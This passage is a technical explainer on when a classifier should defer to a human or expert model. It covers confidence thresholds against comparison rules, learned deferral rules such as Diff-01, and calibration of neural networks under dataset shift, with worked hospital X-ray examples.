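The assumption that people are equally accurate on every case fails in the image-recognition study *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (Mahmood, Lu and Yin, 2024). Working without AI, people correctly identified 86% of everyday objects but only 46% of dog breeds. If we ignore the effort of deciding, the right cutoff equals the person's accuracy, so it should be 0.86 for objects and 0.46 for dogs. No single cutoff suits both, just as none suited the two X-ray films.

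People do adjust to some extent, based on their own confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials, from 27 participants, in which the participant initially disagreed with an AI. Participants were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when they were more confident in their own, as rated on a five-point scale (odds ratio 0.58). The analysis was exploratory and the group was small, but the result suggests that the person's own confidence matters, and the formula leaves it out.

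In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) work out the ideal policy for such a user, which is to accept the AI's answer when its chance of being right, given its displayed confidence, is at least as high as the user's own. When effort is left out, this is the cutoff formula with a different *a* for each case. The policy requires people to know how accurate they are on each case and how often the AI is right at each confidence score. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that people fall short of this.

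An experiment with 110 people tested whether a less accurate AI could be more useful. Participants watched moving dots and judged which colour was most common, then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their minds. Three of the AIs were 66% accurate, but their confidence differed in how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89. People using them reached final accuracies of 67%, 69% and 73%, respectively. Another AI was only 55% accurate, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, and people using it reached 78%.

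That is close to the best they could have done. Their own judgement was 57% accurate before they saw the advice. If they had accepted the AI's answer whenever it was right and otherwise relied on their own judgement, they would have reached about 81%, assuming they were no less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong. Participants learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they had an unusually good chance to find out what the scores meant.

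Mahmood and colleagues found a similar advantage by training an image classifier to concentrate on the pictures that people found hard. They compared it with a standard classifier in an experiment with 130 people. The new classifier was less accurate on the test pictures (67% against 73%), but people using it were right 75% of the time, compared with 68% for those using the standard one. These two experiments support the claim in Bansal and colleagues' title better than that paper's own results on real data do, though neither experiment used its training method.

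### When people and the model don't combine well

People can make bad decisions even when an AI's confidence is accurate and they respond to it sensibly. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) demonstrated this with a card game. Each of 703 participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. In three of the four groups, the AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated. On average, people were more likely to choose red when the AI's probability was higher and when they had felt surer of red themselves.

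In one of those groups, the researchers rigged the sample of cards people saw. When the pile contained more red cards than the AI's probability suggested, people were more likely to see black ones, and vice versa. Their own impression was therefore misleading once they knew the AI's probability. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) had already shown in theory that under such conditions, any policy of trusting the AI more when its confidence is higher is suboptimal. In the game, people who started with the wrong guess corrected it less often in the rigged group than in the two groups where their impressions fitted the AI's probabilities better, by an estimated 15 percentage points or more.

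People may also reject advice for reasons that the payoffs omit. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) considers a worker whose employer can see when they rely on AI and penalises them for it. The worker will rationally ignore some advice that would improve their accuracy. In Bansal and colleagues' model, a penalty of 0.2 for accepting advice would raise the cutoff in the main example from 0.75 to 0.85.

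Errors on cases people solve themselves may still do harm, because people see those errors and may trust the classifier less as a result. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) assume that people follow their own judgement when they feel sure. When they are unsure, they accept the classifier's answer with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases they feel sure about. If it contradicts them on 30% of those cases, they will accept only 70% of its advice on the rest. Under this assumption, a classifier that sacrifices accuracy where people are confident would have less influence on the cases where they need help.

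Amin and colleagues propose switching between two models, one that tends to agree with people when they are confident and another that specialises in the cases they find hard. In simulations based on human data, this raised team accuracy by up to 6% over a single model trained for the team. The live experiment by Mahmood and colleagues suggests the loss of trust can be modest. Their specialised classifier was right on only 63% of the everyday objects, against 86% for the standard one, yet people using it still did better on the dogs. But each person saw only 18 pictures, so distrust had little time to build up.

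Trust also depends on how often the system gives advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time. For the other, the AI withheld advice on a random subset, and participants knew that it advised selectively. The advice was equally good in both groups. Selective advice raised acceptance among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, and tended to lower it among those who did not. Deferring some cases may therefore change how people treat a classifier's remaining answers, if they still have the final say.

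Professional radiologists depart from the rational model in another way. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although both may reflect the same features of an image. The researchers conclude that, unless such mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist working alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

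## When is the classifier's own confidence enough?

Unlike the threshold rule, the comparison rule needs data about the expert. Jitkrittum and colleagues ask when that data makes a difference. For most of their argument, they assume that the fixed classifier's confidence is accurate, meaning that it equals the true chance that its answer is right. Even with accurate confidence, the threshold rule can do worse than never deferring.

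### The ordering condition

Write p(x) for the chance that the classifier's answer on input x is right, and q(x) for the expert's chance. Suppose the classifier starts by answering everything. Handing x to the expert then changes the expected loss by p(x) − q(x) + c, because the system gives up the classifier's chance of being right, gains the expert's and pays the cost of asking. The loss of any deferral rule is therefore

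L(r) = P(h(x) ≠ y) + E[r(x) · (p(x) − q(x) + c)]

where E is the average over all inputs. The loss is lowest when the rule defers exactly those inputs for which q(x) − p(x) > c, which is the comparison rule with a margin. The same formula gives the price of a wrong decision on x, which is the size of the term p(x) − q(x) + c. Confusing two near-equals costs little, but sending a case to a much weaker expert costs a lot.

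As c falls, the optimal rule defers more inputs, starting with those where the classifier's advantage over the expert, p(x) − q(x), is lowest. The threshold rule starts with those where p(x) is lowest. If p(x) − q(x) and p(x) put the inputs in the same order, both rules defer the same inputs at every deferral rate, so they have the same deferral curve. This is Lemma 4.1 in Jitkrittum and colleagues, and their proof is essentially the same argument.

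An expert who is equally good on every input meets the condition, because subtracting a constant from p(x) doesn't change the order. The condition also holds if the expert's accuracy depends only on the classifier's confidence, as long as the accuracy rises more slowly than the confidence. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of the films where the model has confidence 0.60, and on 95% of those where it has 0.90. The model's advantage still rises, from −0.20 to −0.05, so the order doesn't change. This may be why thresholds often work well when the expert is more accurate than the classifier on all kinds of input.

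Jitkrittum and colleagues describe the condition as holding "if and only if" the threshold rule is optimal, but they prove only that it is sufficient, and it isn't strictly necessary. For example, a classifier might be right on 60% of one kind of film and 80% of another, equally common kind, while the expert is right on 70% and 90%. The classifier's advantage is −0.10 on both, so the two kinds tie when ranked by advantage but not when ranked by confidence. The threshold rule is still optimal, because deferring either kind raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. Optimality requires that no sizeable group of kept inputs would gain more from the expert than a group of deferred ones. Otherwise, swapping equal numbers from the two groups would raise accuracy without changing the deferral rate.

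The lemma concerns the whole curve and does not specify a cutoff. A hospital that sets the cutoff too high may rank its films correctly and still defer too many.

### Three groups of films

Suppose a hospital's films fall into three groups of equal size. The classifier's confidence matches its accuracy in each.

| Group | Classifier | Expert | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
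| Subtle | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Blurred | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

The expert is far better on the subtle films, but nobody reads the blurred ones well. Between the blurred and the subtle films, the classifier's accuracy rises by 0.15 and the expert's by 0.45, so the ordering condition fails. System accuracy then depends heavily on which films the rule defers:

| Share deferred | Lowest confidence first | At random | Best choice |
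|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| One third | 71.7% | 75.8% | 81.7% |
| Two thirds | 80.0% | 78.2% | 82.3% |
| All | 80.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% |

If the radiologist has time for a third of the films, the threshold rule defers the blurred ones. This makes the system less accurate than it would be with no radiologist or with films chosen at random. Deferring the subtle films instead raises accuracy by more than eight percentage points.

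No confidence cutoff can defer the subtle films without also deferring the blurred ones, so the best cutoff defers every film, which gives 80.7% accuracy. Deferring only the subtle films gives 81.7% with a third as many consultations. It is also optimal when a consultation costs between 0.02 and 0.25.

### Checking only the cases the classifier keeps

A hospital could easily miss this failure if it monitored only the films that the classifier reads itself, because accuracy on those films rises as the classifier defers more. With no deferral, the classifier is right on 73.3% of all films. It is right on 82.5% of the films it keeps once the blurred ones go to the radiologist, and on 95% once the subtle ones go too.

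*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that accuracy on the kept cases never falls as the cutoff rises if there are no "inversion zones", which are bands of confidence where the system is more accurate than it is on all cases above the band. The proof uses the fact that accuracy above a low cutoff is a weighted average of the accuracy above a higher cutoff and the accuracy in the band between them. Removing the band therefore raises the average, or leaves it unchanged, exactly when the band is no more accurate than the cases above it.

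A stricter condition is rank alignment, which means the classifier is always at least as likely to be right on a higher-confidence case as on a lower-confidence one. Rank alignment rules out inversion zones, but a classifier can have no inversion zones and still lack rank alignment. Suppose three equal groups, in order of rising confidence, have accuracies of 60%, 50% and 90%. Rank alignment fails because the lowest-confidence group is more accurate than the middle one. But deferring the lowest group raises accuracy on the kept cases from 66.7% to 70%, and deferring the middle group as well raises it to 90%, so there is no inversion zone.

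Doku recommends testing both conditions on held-out data before using a cutoff. A model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways showed no inversions. It was right on 35% of all stays, 64% of the 23% it was most confident about, and 93% of the 3% it was most confident about. In data on online advertising, a hand-tuned confidence score produced an inversion, with purchases more common in the low-confidence group (9.3%) than in the medium one (6.9%). A simple model trained on the same features removed the inversion, so the hand-tuned score was at fault.

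The condition's failure was harder to fix for predictions of film ratings, where confidence was the number of past ratings for the user and the film. For new users, withholding the least confident quarter of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. But when the model predicted later ratings from earlier ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 with the least confident 10% withheld, then rose to 1.035 at 25%. Doku explains that a count of past ratings shows where data is scarce but not where tastes have changed. Resetting the cutoffs on recent data did not help, but using disagreement among five models as the confidence score cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001. Doku acknowledges that the evidence for this failure comes from a single dataset.

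The theorem suits systems that fall back on a fixed default. The three groups of films pass both tests, but passing them provides no evidence about q(x), because the theorem has no term for the expert.

### Learning the expert's advantage

The obvious solution is to estimate q(x) − p(x) and rank by that. In a cascade, the estimate has to come from the smaller model's output alone. Jitkrittum and colleagues compare three post-hoc rules, which they fit once the classifier is fixed. For each rule, they train a small network on held-out images to predict a different target. The last column shows each target for an image where the expert assigns probability 0.85 to the true label, while the classifier assigns 0.30 to it and 0.60 to a wrong label.

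| Rule | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | 1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the classifier is right, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Diff-Prob | Expert's probability for the true label minus the classifier's | 0.55 |
| MaxProb | Expert's highest probability | 0.85 |

Diff-01 and Diff-Prob defer when the prediction exceeds c. MaxProb first subtracts the classifier's confidence from the prediction, so a perfect prediction in the example would give a score of 0.25.

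Diff-01 is the most direct of the three, and Soen and colleagues use it as a baseline with the signs reversed. Its network minimises squared error, so its best prediction is the average of the target, which is exactly q(x) − p(x). Training it requires only a record of whether the classifier and the expert were right, so it also works with a human expert. Diff-Prob uses more of the information in each model's output, but Jitkrittum and colleagues train it on absolute error, which is lowest at the median rather than the average. Even with unlimited data, it therefore estimates something slightly different from the expert's advantage. MaxProb doesn't require true labels, which could make it easier to train, but it is only as good as the expert's own confidence.

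The network's inputs are the classifier's ten highest probabilities, its predicted class, and the entropy of its probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Including the predicted class lets the network learn to defer an uncertain "beagle" but keep an equally uncertain "teapot", which no single confidence threshold can do. The network has only two small hidden layers and trains in a few minutes.

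### Where a threshold does as well as anything

Jitkrittum and colleagues first tested a case that should suit the threshold rule. A tiny network with two hidden units classified handwritten digits, and the expert was a far larger, highly accurate network. With q(x) nearly constant, the threshold rule was competitive with all the learned rules.

Confidence-based deferral was also competitive on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, when both models had been trained on every category. The classifier was MobileNet V2, a network small enough for a phone, and the expert was the larger EfficientNet B0. When Soen and colleagues later repeated this experiment, the classifier alone was right on 67.57% of the images and the expert alone on 70.79%. Deferring the half of the images on which the classifier was least confident gave 70.92%, slightly more than either model alone. The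 best learned rules reached 71.01%. At a deferral rate of 25%, the gap widened to about a third of a percentage point, with 70.01% for confidence and 70.36% for the learned rule MaxProb.

Jitkrittum and colleagues offer an explanation for results like these. If the expert's output equals the true class probabilities, its chance of being right is the largest of those probabilities. The classifier's highest probability is already an estimate of that number, so a network given only the classifier's output is unlikely to estimate it better. The argument is weakest when the classifier also has the true probabilities, because deferring to the expert would then not improve accuracy. It works best for a classifier that can identify hard images but can't classify them reliably.

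Post-hoc rules also do no better than a confidence threshold when the classifier's output doesn't help predict where the expert will fail. The best estimate of the expert's chance of being right is then the expert's average success rate. MaxProb subtracts the classifier's confidence from that constant, which makes it a threshold rule.

### Specialist experts

To break the ordering condition, Jitkrittum and colleagues made the expert a dog specialist by training it on all the images in ImageNet's 119 dog categories but only 4% or 2% of the rest. They still trained the classifier on all the images. When the classifier has low confidence on an image of a teapot, the threshold rule defers it to the specialist, even though the specialist will probably do worse.

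The accuracies from Soen and colleagues' version of the experiment are as follows, in per cent:

| Non-dog images in the expert's training | Expert alone | Deferral rate | Random | Confidence | MaxProb | Diff-01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.79 | 25% | 68.38 | 70.01 | 70.36 | 70.17 |
| 4% | 43.07 | 25% | 61.45 | 63.69 | 65.25 | 66.12 |
| 4% | 43.07 | 75% | 49.20 | 48.28 | 52.32 | 53.86 |
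| 2% | 34.10 | 25% | 59.20 | 62.94 | 64.79 | 65.42 |
| 2% | 34.10 | 75% | 42.47 | 43.10 | 47.00 | 48.15 |

With the specialists, Diff-01 beat confidence by about 2.5 points at the lower deferral rate and by 5 or more at the higher one. With the 4% specialist, deferring by confidence did worse than deferring at random at the higher rate, which can happen only when confidence ranks many images in the wrong order for deferral.

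Still, every figure for a specialist in the table is lower than the 67.57% that the classifier achieved alone, so nobody who could choose the deferral rate would use these systems. Dogs make up only about 12% of the images, so a rule that must defer a quarter of all images has to send the expert many that aren't dogs, which the expert can't recognise. The table therefore shows how well each rule limits the loss of accuracy from deferring too much.

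Deferral adds little accuracy at a sensible deferral rate. On the images without dogs, the classifier was right 67.14% of the time and the 4% specialist 38.27%. Together with the overall figures, this implies that on dogs the classifier was right about 71% of the time and the specialist about 79%. Sending every dog image and no others to the specialist would give an overall accuracy of roughly 68.5%, less than one point above the classifier alone. Jitkrittum and colleagues report that their learned rules gained most at low deferral rates, where such a system would run in practice.

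To see why confidence misleads here, they also grouped images by the classifier's confidence. Low confidence systematically overstated the chance that the classifier was wrong *and* the expert was right, which is the chance that matters for deferral. Using the specialist's own confidence is not a safe fix. A specialist trained only on dogs was sometimes highly confident about images without any, because it had no other categories to choose from. A comparison rule that used those scores unadjusted could send it the wrong images. The probability that the specialist gives to the true label is low for every image without a dog, so it avoids this problem, but it is available only in training.

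Soen and colleagues found the same weakness in medical images. They trained their expert on all the melanomas and moles in a set of skin lesions, but on only a fifth of the examples in other categories. They report that deferring on confidence did extremely badly.

### Noisy labels

In the next experiment, the expert is only as accurate as the classifier on the doubtful cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and replaced the training labels of 10 or 25 categories with random ones. They trained both the classifier and a slightly larger expert on the corrupted data. Neither could learn much about the affected categories, so both p(x) and q(x) were low there, and the gain from deferring was close to zero.

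The threshold rule still defers such images first, because they have the lowest confidence. If neither model can classify a quarter of the images correctly and the deferral limit is also a quarter, the rule could use up the limit without correcting a single error. The learned rules were more accurate than the threshold rule over a wide range of deferral rates. They could learn not to defer images with extremely low confidence, which left more deferrals for images where a better model would help.

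Random relabelling is artificial noise, so Jitkrittum and colleagues repeated the test on a version of ImageNet with real labelling errors, at a noise rate of 60%. Diff-01 again did significantly better than confidence. The learned rules also did better than confidence with 25 noisy categories in a cascade of three networks, where each network could pass an image on to the next.

The same argument applies to any case that is hard because the possible answers are almost equally likely. The classifier's confidence drops both for an ambiguous X-ray and for one that only needs a better reader, so a confidence threshold cannot separate the two.

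### Shifted class frequencies

The last experiment breaks the assumption of accurate confidence as well as the ordering condition. Jitkrittum and colleagues used 500 training images for each of 25 or 50 CIFAR-100 categories and 50 images for each of the remaining categories. The test images were spread evenly over all 100 categories.

A classifier trained on such data learns that some categories are rare, which distorts its confidence when those categories become more common. Suppose the common category has ten times as many training images as the rare one, and the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 for the common category and 0.2 for the rare one. If these probabilities are correct for the training frequencies, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the common category. When the two categories are equally frequent, those odds fall by a factor of 10 to 0.4 to 1, so the common category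 is right only 29% of the time. A threshold rule with a cutoff of 0.7 would still leave this image to the classifier, because its reported confidence is 0.8.

The expert in this experiment was a much deeper network that was more accurate on the rare categories, so images from those categories were the most worth deferring. Diff-01 learned to defer them, and its lead over confidence was clearer when more of the categories were rare. When the training data was spread evenly across categories, the learned rules gained little or nothing. In Soen and colleagues' version, with 25 common categories and a deferral rate of 10%, confidence raised accuracy from about 39.7% to 40.7%, and Diff-01 raised it to 41.8%. Random deferral would have given about 40.2%.

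The lost accuracy has two causes, which the experiment doesn't separate. Some of the loss comes from confidence scores that no longer match the classifier's accuracy, and correcting those scores might recover it. The rest comes from the expert's advantage varying between categories, which even a perfectly accurate threshold wouldn't fix.

### How the learned rules fail

A learned rule needs held-out images, and Jitkrittum and colleagues had 5,000 for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for ImageNet, which was not always enough. When the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the other images, the expert's advantage was harder to predict. Diff-01 then had a much better deferral curve on the images it had trained on than on new ones, even though its network was tiny. This may be partly because its target is 0 whenever both models are right or both are wrong, so only the remaining images show which model to prefer.

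Soen and colleagues found a worse case in images of bowel tissue, where the expert specialised in three of nine categories. At a deferral rate of 25%, MaxProb reached 87.1%, while Diff-01 reached 84.9%, about the same as the classifier alone. They suggest that overfitting was the cause. But Diff-01 was among the best methods on the skin lesions. A hospital could not have known in advance which rule to trust, so it would need further held-out data to choose.

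Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a guarantee for Diff-01, but it is loose. The rule's loss exceeds the optimal loss by at most twice the root-mean-square error of its estimated advantage. If that error is 0.05, the system's accuracy could still be up to ten percentage points below optimal. The part of the bound due to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of held-out images, so halving it takes 16 times as many images. The rest depends on how well the chosen kind of network can represent the true advantage, and more data does not reduce it.

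The held-out images must also resemble later cases. Soen and colleagues kept theirs clean even when they corrupted the data for the classifier and expert, and they warn that a shift between the held-out data and later cases could noticeably reduce performance. A hospital whose only labelled films contain the same errors as its training data would do worse than these experiments suggest.

### Deferral as a ratio of two distributions

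Soen and colleagues reweight the data to get a mixture of cases that favours the classifier, with a penalty for moving too far from the real mixture, and then do the same for the expert. In each mixture, a case gets the weight exp(−ℓ/γ), where ℓ is the classifier's or expert's loss on that case and γ, the temperature, controls how strongly errors count. If a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1 and γ is 0.5, the weights are 1 and about 0.14. The rule defers a case when its weight in the classifier's mixture is low relative to its weight in the expert's.

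For a new input the true answer is unknown, so a small network estimates this ratio. The network trains on every image twice, once labelled "classifier" with the classifier's weight and once labelled "expert" with the expert's weight, and learns to predict the label. If only the expert was right, the classifier's weight is 0.14 and the expert's is 1, which pushes the network towards deferring similar images. If both were wrong, both weights are 0.14 and the image has little influence, whereas Diff-01 gives it the same influence as any other image.

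The connection to Diff-01 is close. Soen and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, with squared loss for the network, the ideal score becomes

(p(x) − q(x)) / (p(x) + q(x))

This score has the same sign as the classifier's advantage, so when asking is free, it leads to the same decisions as the comparison rule. But dividing by the sum can change which films are deferred first. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of one kind of film and the expert on 98%, while on another kind the figures are 10% and 16%. Deferring the first kind corrects 8 errors per 100 films and deferring the second corrects 6. The scores are about −0.04 and −0.23, so the rule would defer the second kind before the first. When deferrals are tightly limited, the rule therefore makes a milder form of the threshold rule's mistake.

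Soen and colleagues offer a theoretical remedy for losses that count only right and wrong answers. They prove that, for any one cost c, a suitable pair of temperatures and cutoff make the method reach the optimal rule as training approaches perfection. The two temperatures must differ from each other whenever c is above zero. The guarantee holds only for the chosen c, and changing the temperatures means retraining the network.

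In practice they mostly used equal temperatures and a smoother loss. They tested the method on CIFAR-100 and the two medical datasets, with noisy labels, rare categories and specialist experts. They report that it came first or second in all these corrupted settings, while every rival did poorly in at least one. On clean data, the methods performed similarly. Diff-01 beat the new method on CIFAR-100 with rare categories and on the skin lesions. On the bowel tissue, where Diff-01 failed, one version of the new method reached 87.1% at a deferral rate of 25%, but another reached only 86.2%.

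Its lead on ImageNet was narrow. With the 4% dog specialist and a deferral rate of 25%, it reached 66.46%, compared with 66.12% for Diff-01. With the 2% specialist, the figures were 65.93% and 65.42%. Both gaps are about the size of Diff-01's variation between runs, or smaller. The eleven runs used the same classifier and expert and retrained only the deferral rule, so they don't show whether the lead would hold for another pair of models.

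The settings that match the theory did worse. With unequal temperatures and a loss that counts only right and wrong answers, accuracy with the 4% specialist was between 64.7% and 64.9%, higher than the 63.7% from confidence alone but lower than the accuracy of both MaxProb and Diff-01.

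## What if the confidence scores are wrong?

The ordering condition assumes accurate confidence, but real scores can be wrong in two ways. They may put cases in the wrong order, giving a doubtful film a higher score than a safe one. Or the order may be right but the level wrong, for example when every score is too high. The threshold rule depends mainly on the order, while the comparison rule also depends on the level because it compares the classifier's score with a second number.

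### Order and level

Suppose the classifier is overconfident about the clear, subtle and blurred films:

| Group | Classifier's accuracy | Reported confidence | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Subtle | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Blurred | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The reported scores put the groups in the same order as the true accuracies, so the threshold rule still defers the same films at every deferral rate, and its deferral curve doesn't change. Only the cutoff has to change. A cutoff of 0.8 would defer the subtle and blurred films if the scores were accurate, but with these scores it defers nothing. This affects a hospital that takes its cutoff from Chow's formula, but not one that chooses it by the share of films its radiologists can read.

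Even with perfect estimates of the expert's accuracy, the comparison rule never defers, because the classifier appears more accurate than the expert in all three groups. It gets 73.3% of the films right. With accurate scores, it would defer the clear and subtle films and get 82.3% right. Forcing it to defer a third of the films hardly helps. The clear films now have the smallest gap between classifier and expert (0.02, against 0.03 for the subtle films), so the rule defers them first, and accuracy is 74.0% instead of 81.7%.

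Errors in the expert's estimated accuracy matter in the same way. If the estimates for the classifier and the expert are both ten points too high, the errors cancel. The rule can make the wrong choice when one estimate is inflated more than the other, which can easily happen when separately trained models produce them.

A confidence score can also be correct on average but useless for ranking cases. A classifier that reported 73.3% for every film in the example would be perfectly calibrated, yet a threshold could only keep all the films or defer them all. The comparison rule would still reach 82.3%, because the expert's accuracy varies enough between films that comparing it with 73.3% gives the right choice for each one.

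But the comparison rule can fail even when the scores are calibrated. Suppose two equally common kinds of film both get a confidence of 0.80, and the classifier is right on 95% of the first kind and 65% of the second. The score is calibrated because the classifier is right on 80% of these films overall. If the expert is right on 85% of the first kind and 75% of the second, the rule defers the first kind to the expert and leaves the second to the classifier, and both choices are wrong. The system is then right on 75% of the films, compared with 80% for the classifier alone and 85% for the opposite choices.

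### Why neural networks are often overconfident

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each. In the example with three groups it is about 22 percentage points.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy, and its calibration error was 16.5 points, compared with 4.9 for the old one.

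Guo and colleagues' explanation starts from log-loss, the quantity that training usually minimises. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can reduce the loss further mainly by becoming more confident. That confidence is justified on the training images, but the network still makes mistakes on new ones. In one training run, the log-loss on test images got worse in the later stages while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so longer training made the network more accurate but its probabilities less reliable. They also found that calibration tended to be worse in larger networks and in those with less regularisation (penalties that discourage extreme solutions), though they don't claim to have shown the cause.

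Newer networks can be underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image classifiers on ImageNet and found this fault in the three most recent designs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of the images with a calibration error of 9.4 points, while an older network was right on 81.8% with an error of 3.8 points. A comparison rule would defer too many cases if its classifier were underconfident, so a hospital can't tell which way its model's scores are off without measuring them.

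### What temperature scaling repairs

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which fits only one number, the temperature T. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score z_k for each category k, and the probability of that category is proportional to exp(z_k). Temperature scaling divides every raw score by T, making the probability proportional to exp(z_k / T). A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. (This T is unrelated to the temperature in the density-ratio method of Soen and colleagues.) The category with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The engineer picks the T that gives the lowest log-loss on held-out cases.

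With two categories, the method raises the odds to the power 1/T. A confidence of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. With T = 2 these become 7 to 1, a confidence of 0.875.

If each film has two possible diagnoses, the best temperature is about 3, and the reported scores for the three groups fall to 0.82, 0.78 and 0.67. These still don't match the true accuracies of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.55, but they are close enough for the comparison rule, which now defers the clear and subtle films and reaches 82.3% accuracy. If it can defer only a third of the films, it correctly starts with the subtle ones.

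Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the deep network's calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3. It did better on the image datasets than several more flexible methods, including one that fits a matrix of numbers. With 100 categories, the matrix method overfitted the held-out images and raised the error to 25.5 points.

When there are only two categories, scaling the confidence scores cannot change the order of the cases, so it cannot change a threshold rule's deferral curve. Mozannar and Sontag applied scaling to both simple rules in their chest X-ray test. Every task in that test had two possible answers, so only the comparison rule could have improved.

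With more than two categories, scaling can change the order in which images rank by confidence. Suppose a classifier gives one image 0.60 and 0.40 for two categories and almost nothing for the others, and gives a second image 0.90 for one category and 0.01 for each of ten others. With T = 2, the first image's confidence falls to 0.55 and the second's falls to 0.49, because scaling raises all ten of the second image's small probabilities. A threshold rule would then defer the second image first. Whether that is an improvement depends on the data.

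Temperature scaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same raw scores. The two kinds of film with confidence 0.80 would keep equal scores at any T. In practice, such errors remain after recalibration. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling to every classifier before searching for confident mistakes, so that any it found would be systematic errors rather than a by-product of poor calibration. Telling these cases apart requires new information, such as another model's answer or a feature that doesn't affect the score.

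### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out cases and later cases come from the same source. A temperature fitted on one hospital's films may be wrong for another's. Confidence became misleading in a similar way in Jitkrittum and colleagues' experiment when the frequencies of the categories changed.

Hekler and colleagues measured calibration on copies of ImageNet photographs corrupted with blur, noise, fog and other damage at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, confidence generally fell less than accuracy did. This made the older networks more overconfident but improved the calibration of the newer ones, which had started out underconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) had already warned that initial underconfidence can offset the overconfidence caused by distribution shift. It found that once temperature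 scaling had removed the initial bias, calibration got worse under shift for every model.

Recalibration can therefore make calibration worse. For EVA, one of the newer networks, temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs raised the calibration error by 1.8 points at the fourth level of image damage and by 3.4 points at the fifth. The scaling had presumably raised the network's confidence because it was too low on clean photographs, but the lower confidence was a better match for its accuracy on badly damaged images.

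The newer networks' robustness did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the networks on pictures of skin lesions and damaged the test pictures in 15 ways. Calibration error again rose with the error rate for all the designs. The researchers suspect that the networks were robust on ImageNet because they had earlier been trained on huge collections of similar photographs.

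Artificial damage may poorly represent the changes that occur in hospitals. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner and chest X-rays from a different population. Models that started from a large pre-trained network were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Averaging several networks also improved calibration. For a single network, the most effective step was to add a few images unrelated to the task, such as photographs of textures, to the recalibration data. But methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data, so a hospital has to decide which matters more.

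Two papers report progress on calibration but not a full solution. *TrustMix* (2026) fits its recalibration on familiar images only. On the most heavily corrupted images, it had the lowest calibration error or tied for the lowest, but its advantage was less consistent on log-loss. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models to state their confidence on mathematics problems. This improved their calibration on two sets of general questions, but gaps between confidence and accuracy remained.

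All these studies measure the level of the scores, whereas a threshold rule needs only their order. Even so, the rule is safe only if the shift affects every case alike. Suppose a hospital adds a second scanner. The classifier has confidence 0.90 on a group of films from the old scanner and is right on 90% of them. On a group from the new scanner, it has confidence 0.95 but is right on only 70%. The scores may rank films correctly within each scanner, but a threshold rule applied to both groups defers the old scanner's films first, even though the classifier is right more often on those.

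### Accuracy gaps between groups

Patients can differ in the same way as scanners. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with ordinary classifiers trained on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then misses fluid in patients without one, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

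The researchers raised the confidence cutoff step by step and measured accuracy on the cases the classifier kept. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On CelebA, where the classifier named the hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell in the worst-off group. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, keeping only the most confident half raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-off group, but from 77% to 95% in the next group. On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, accuracy in the worst-off group sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

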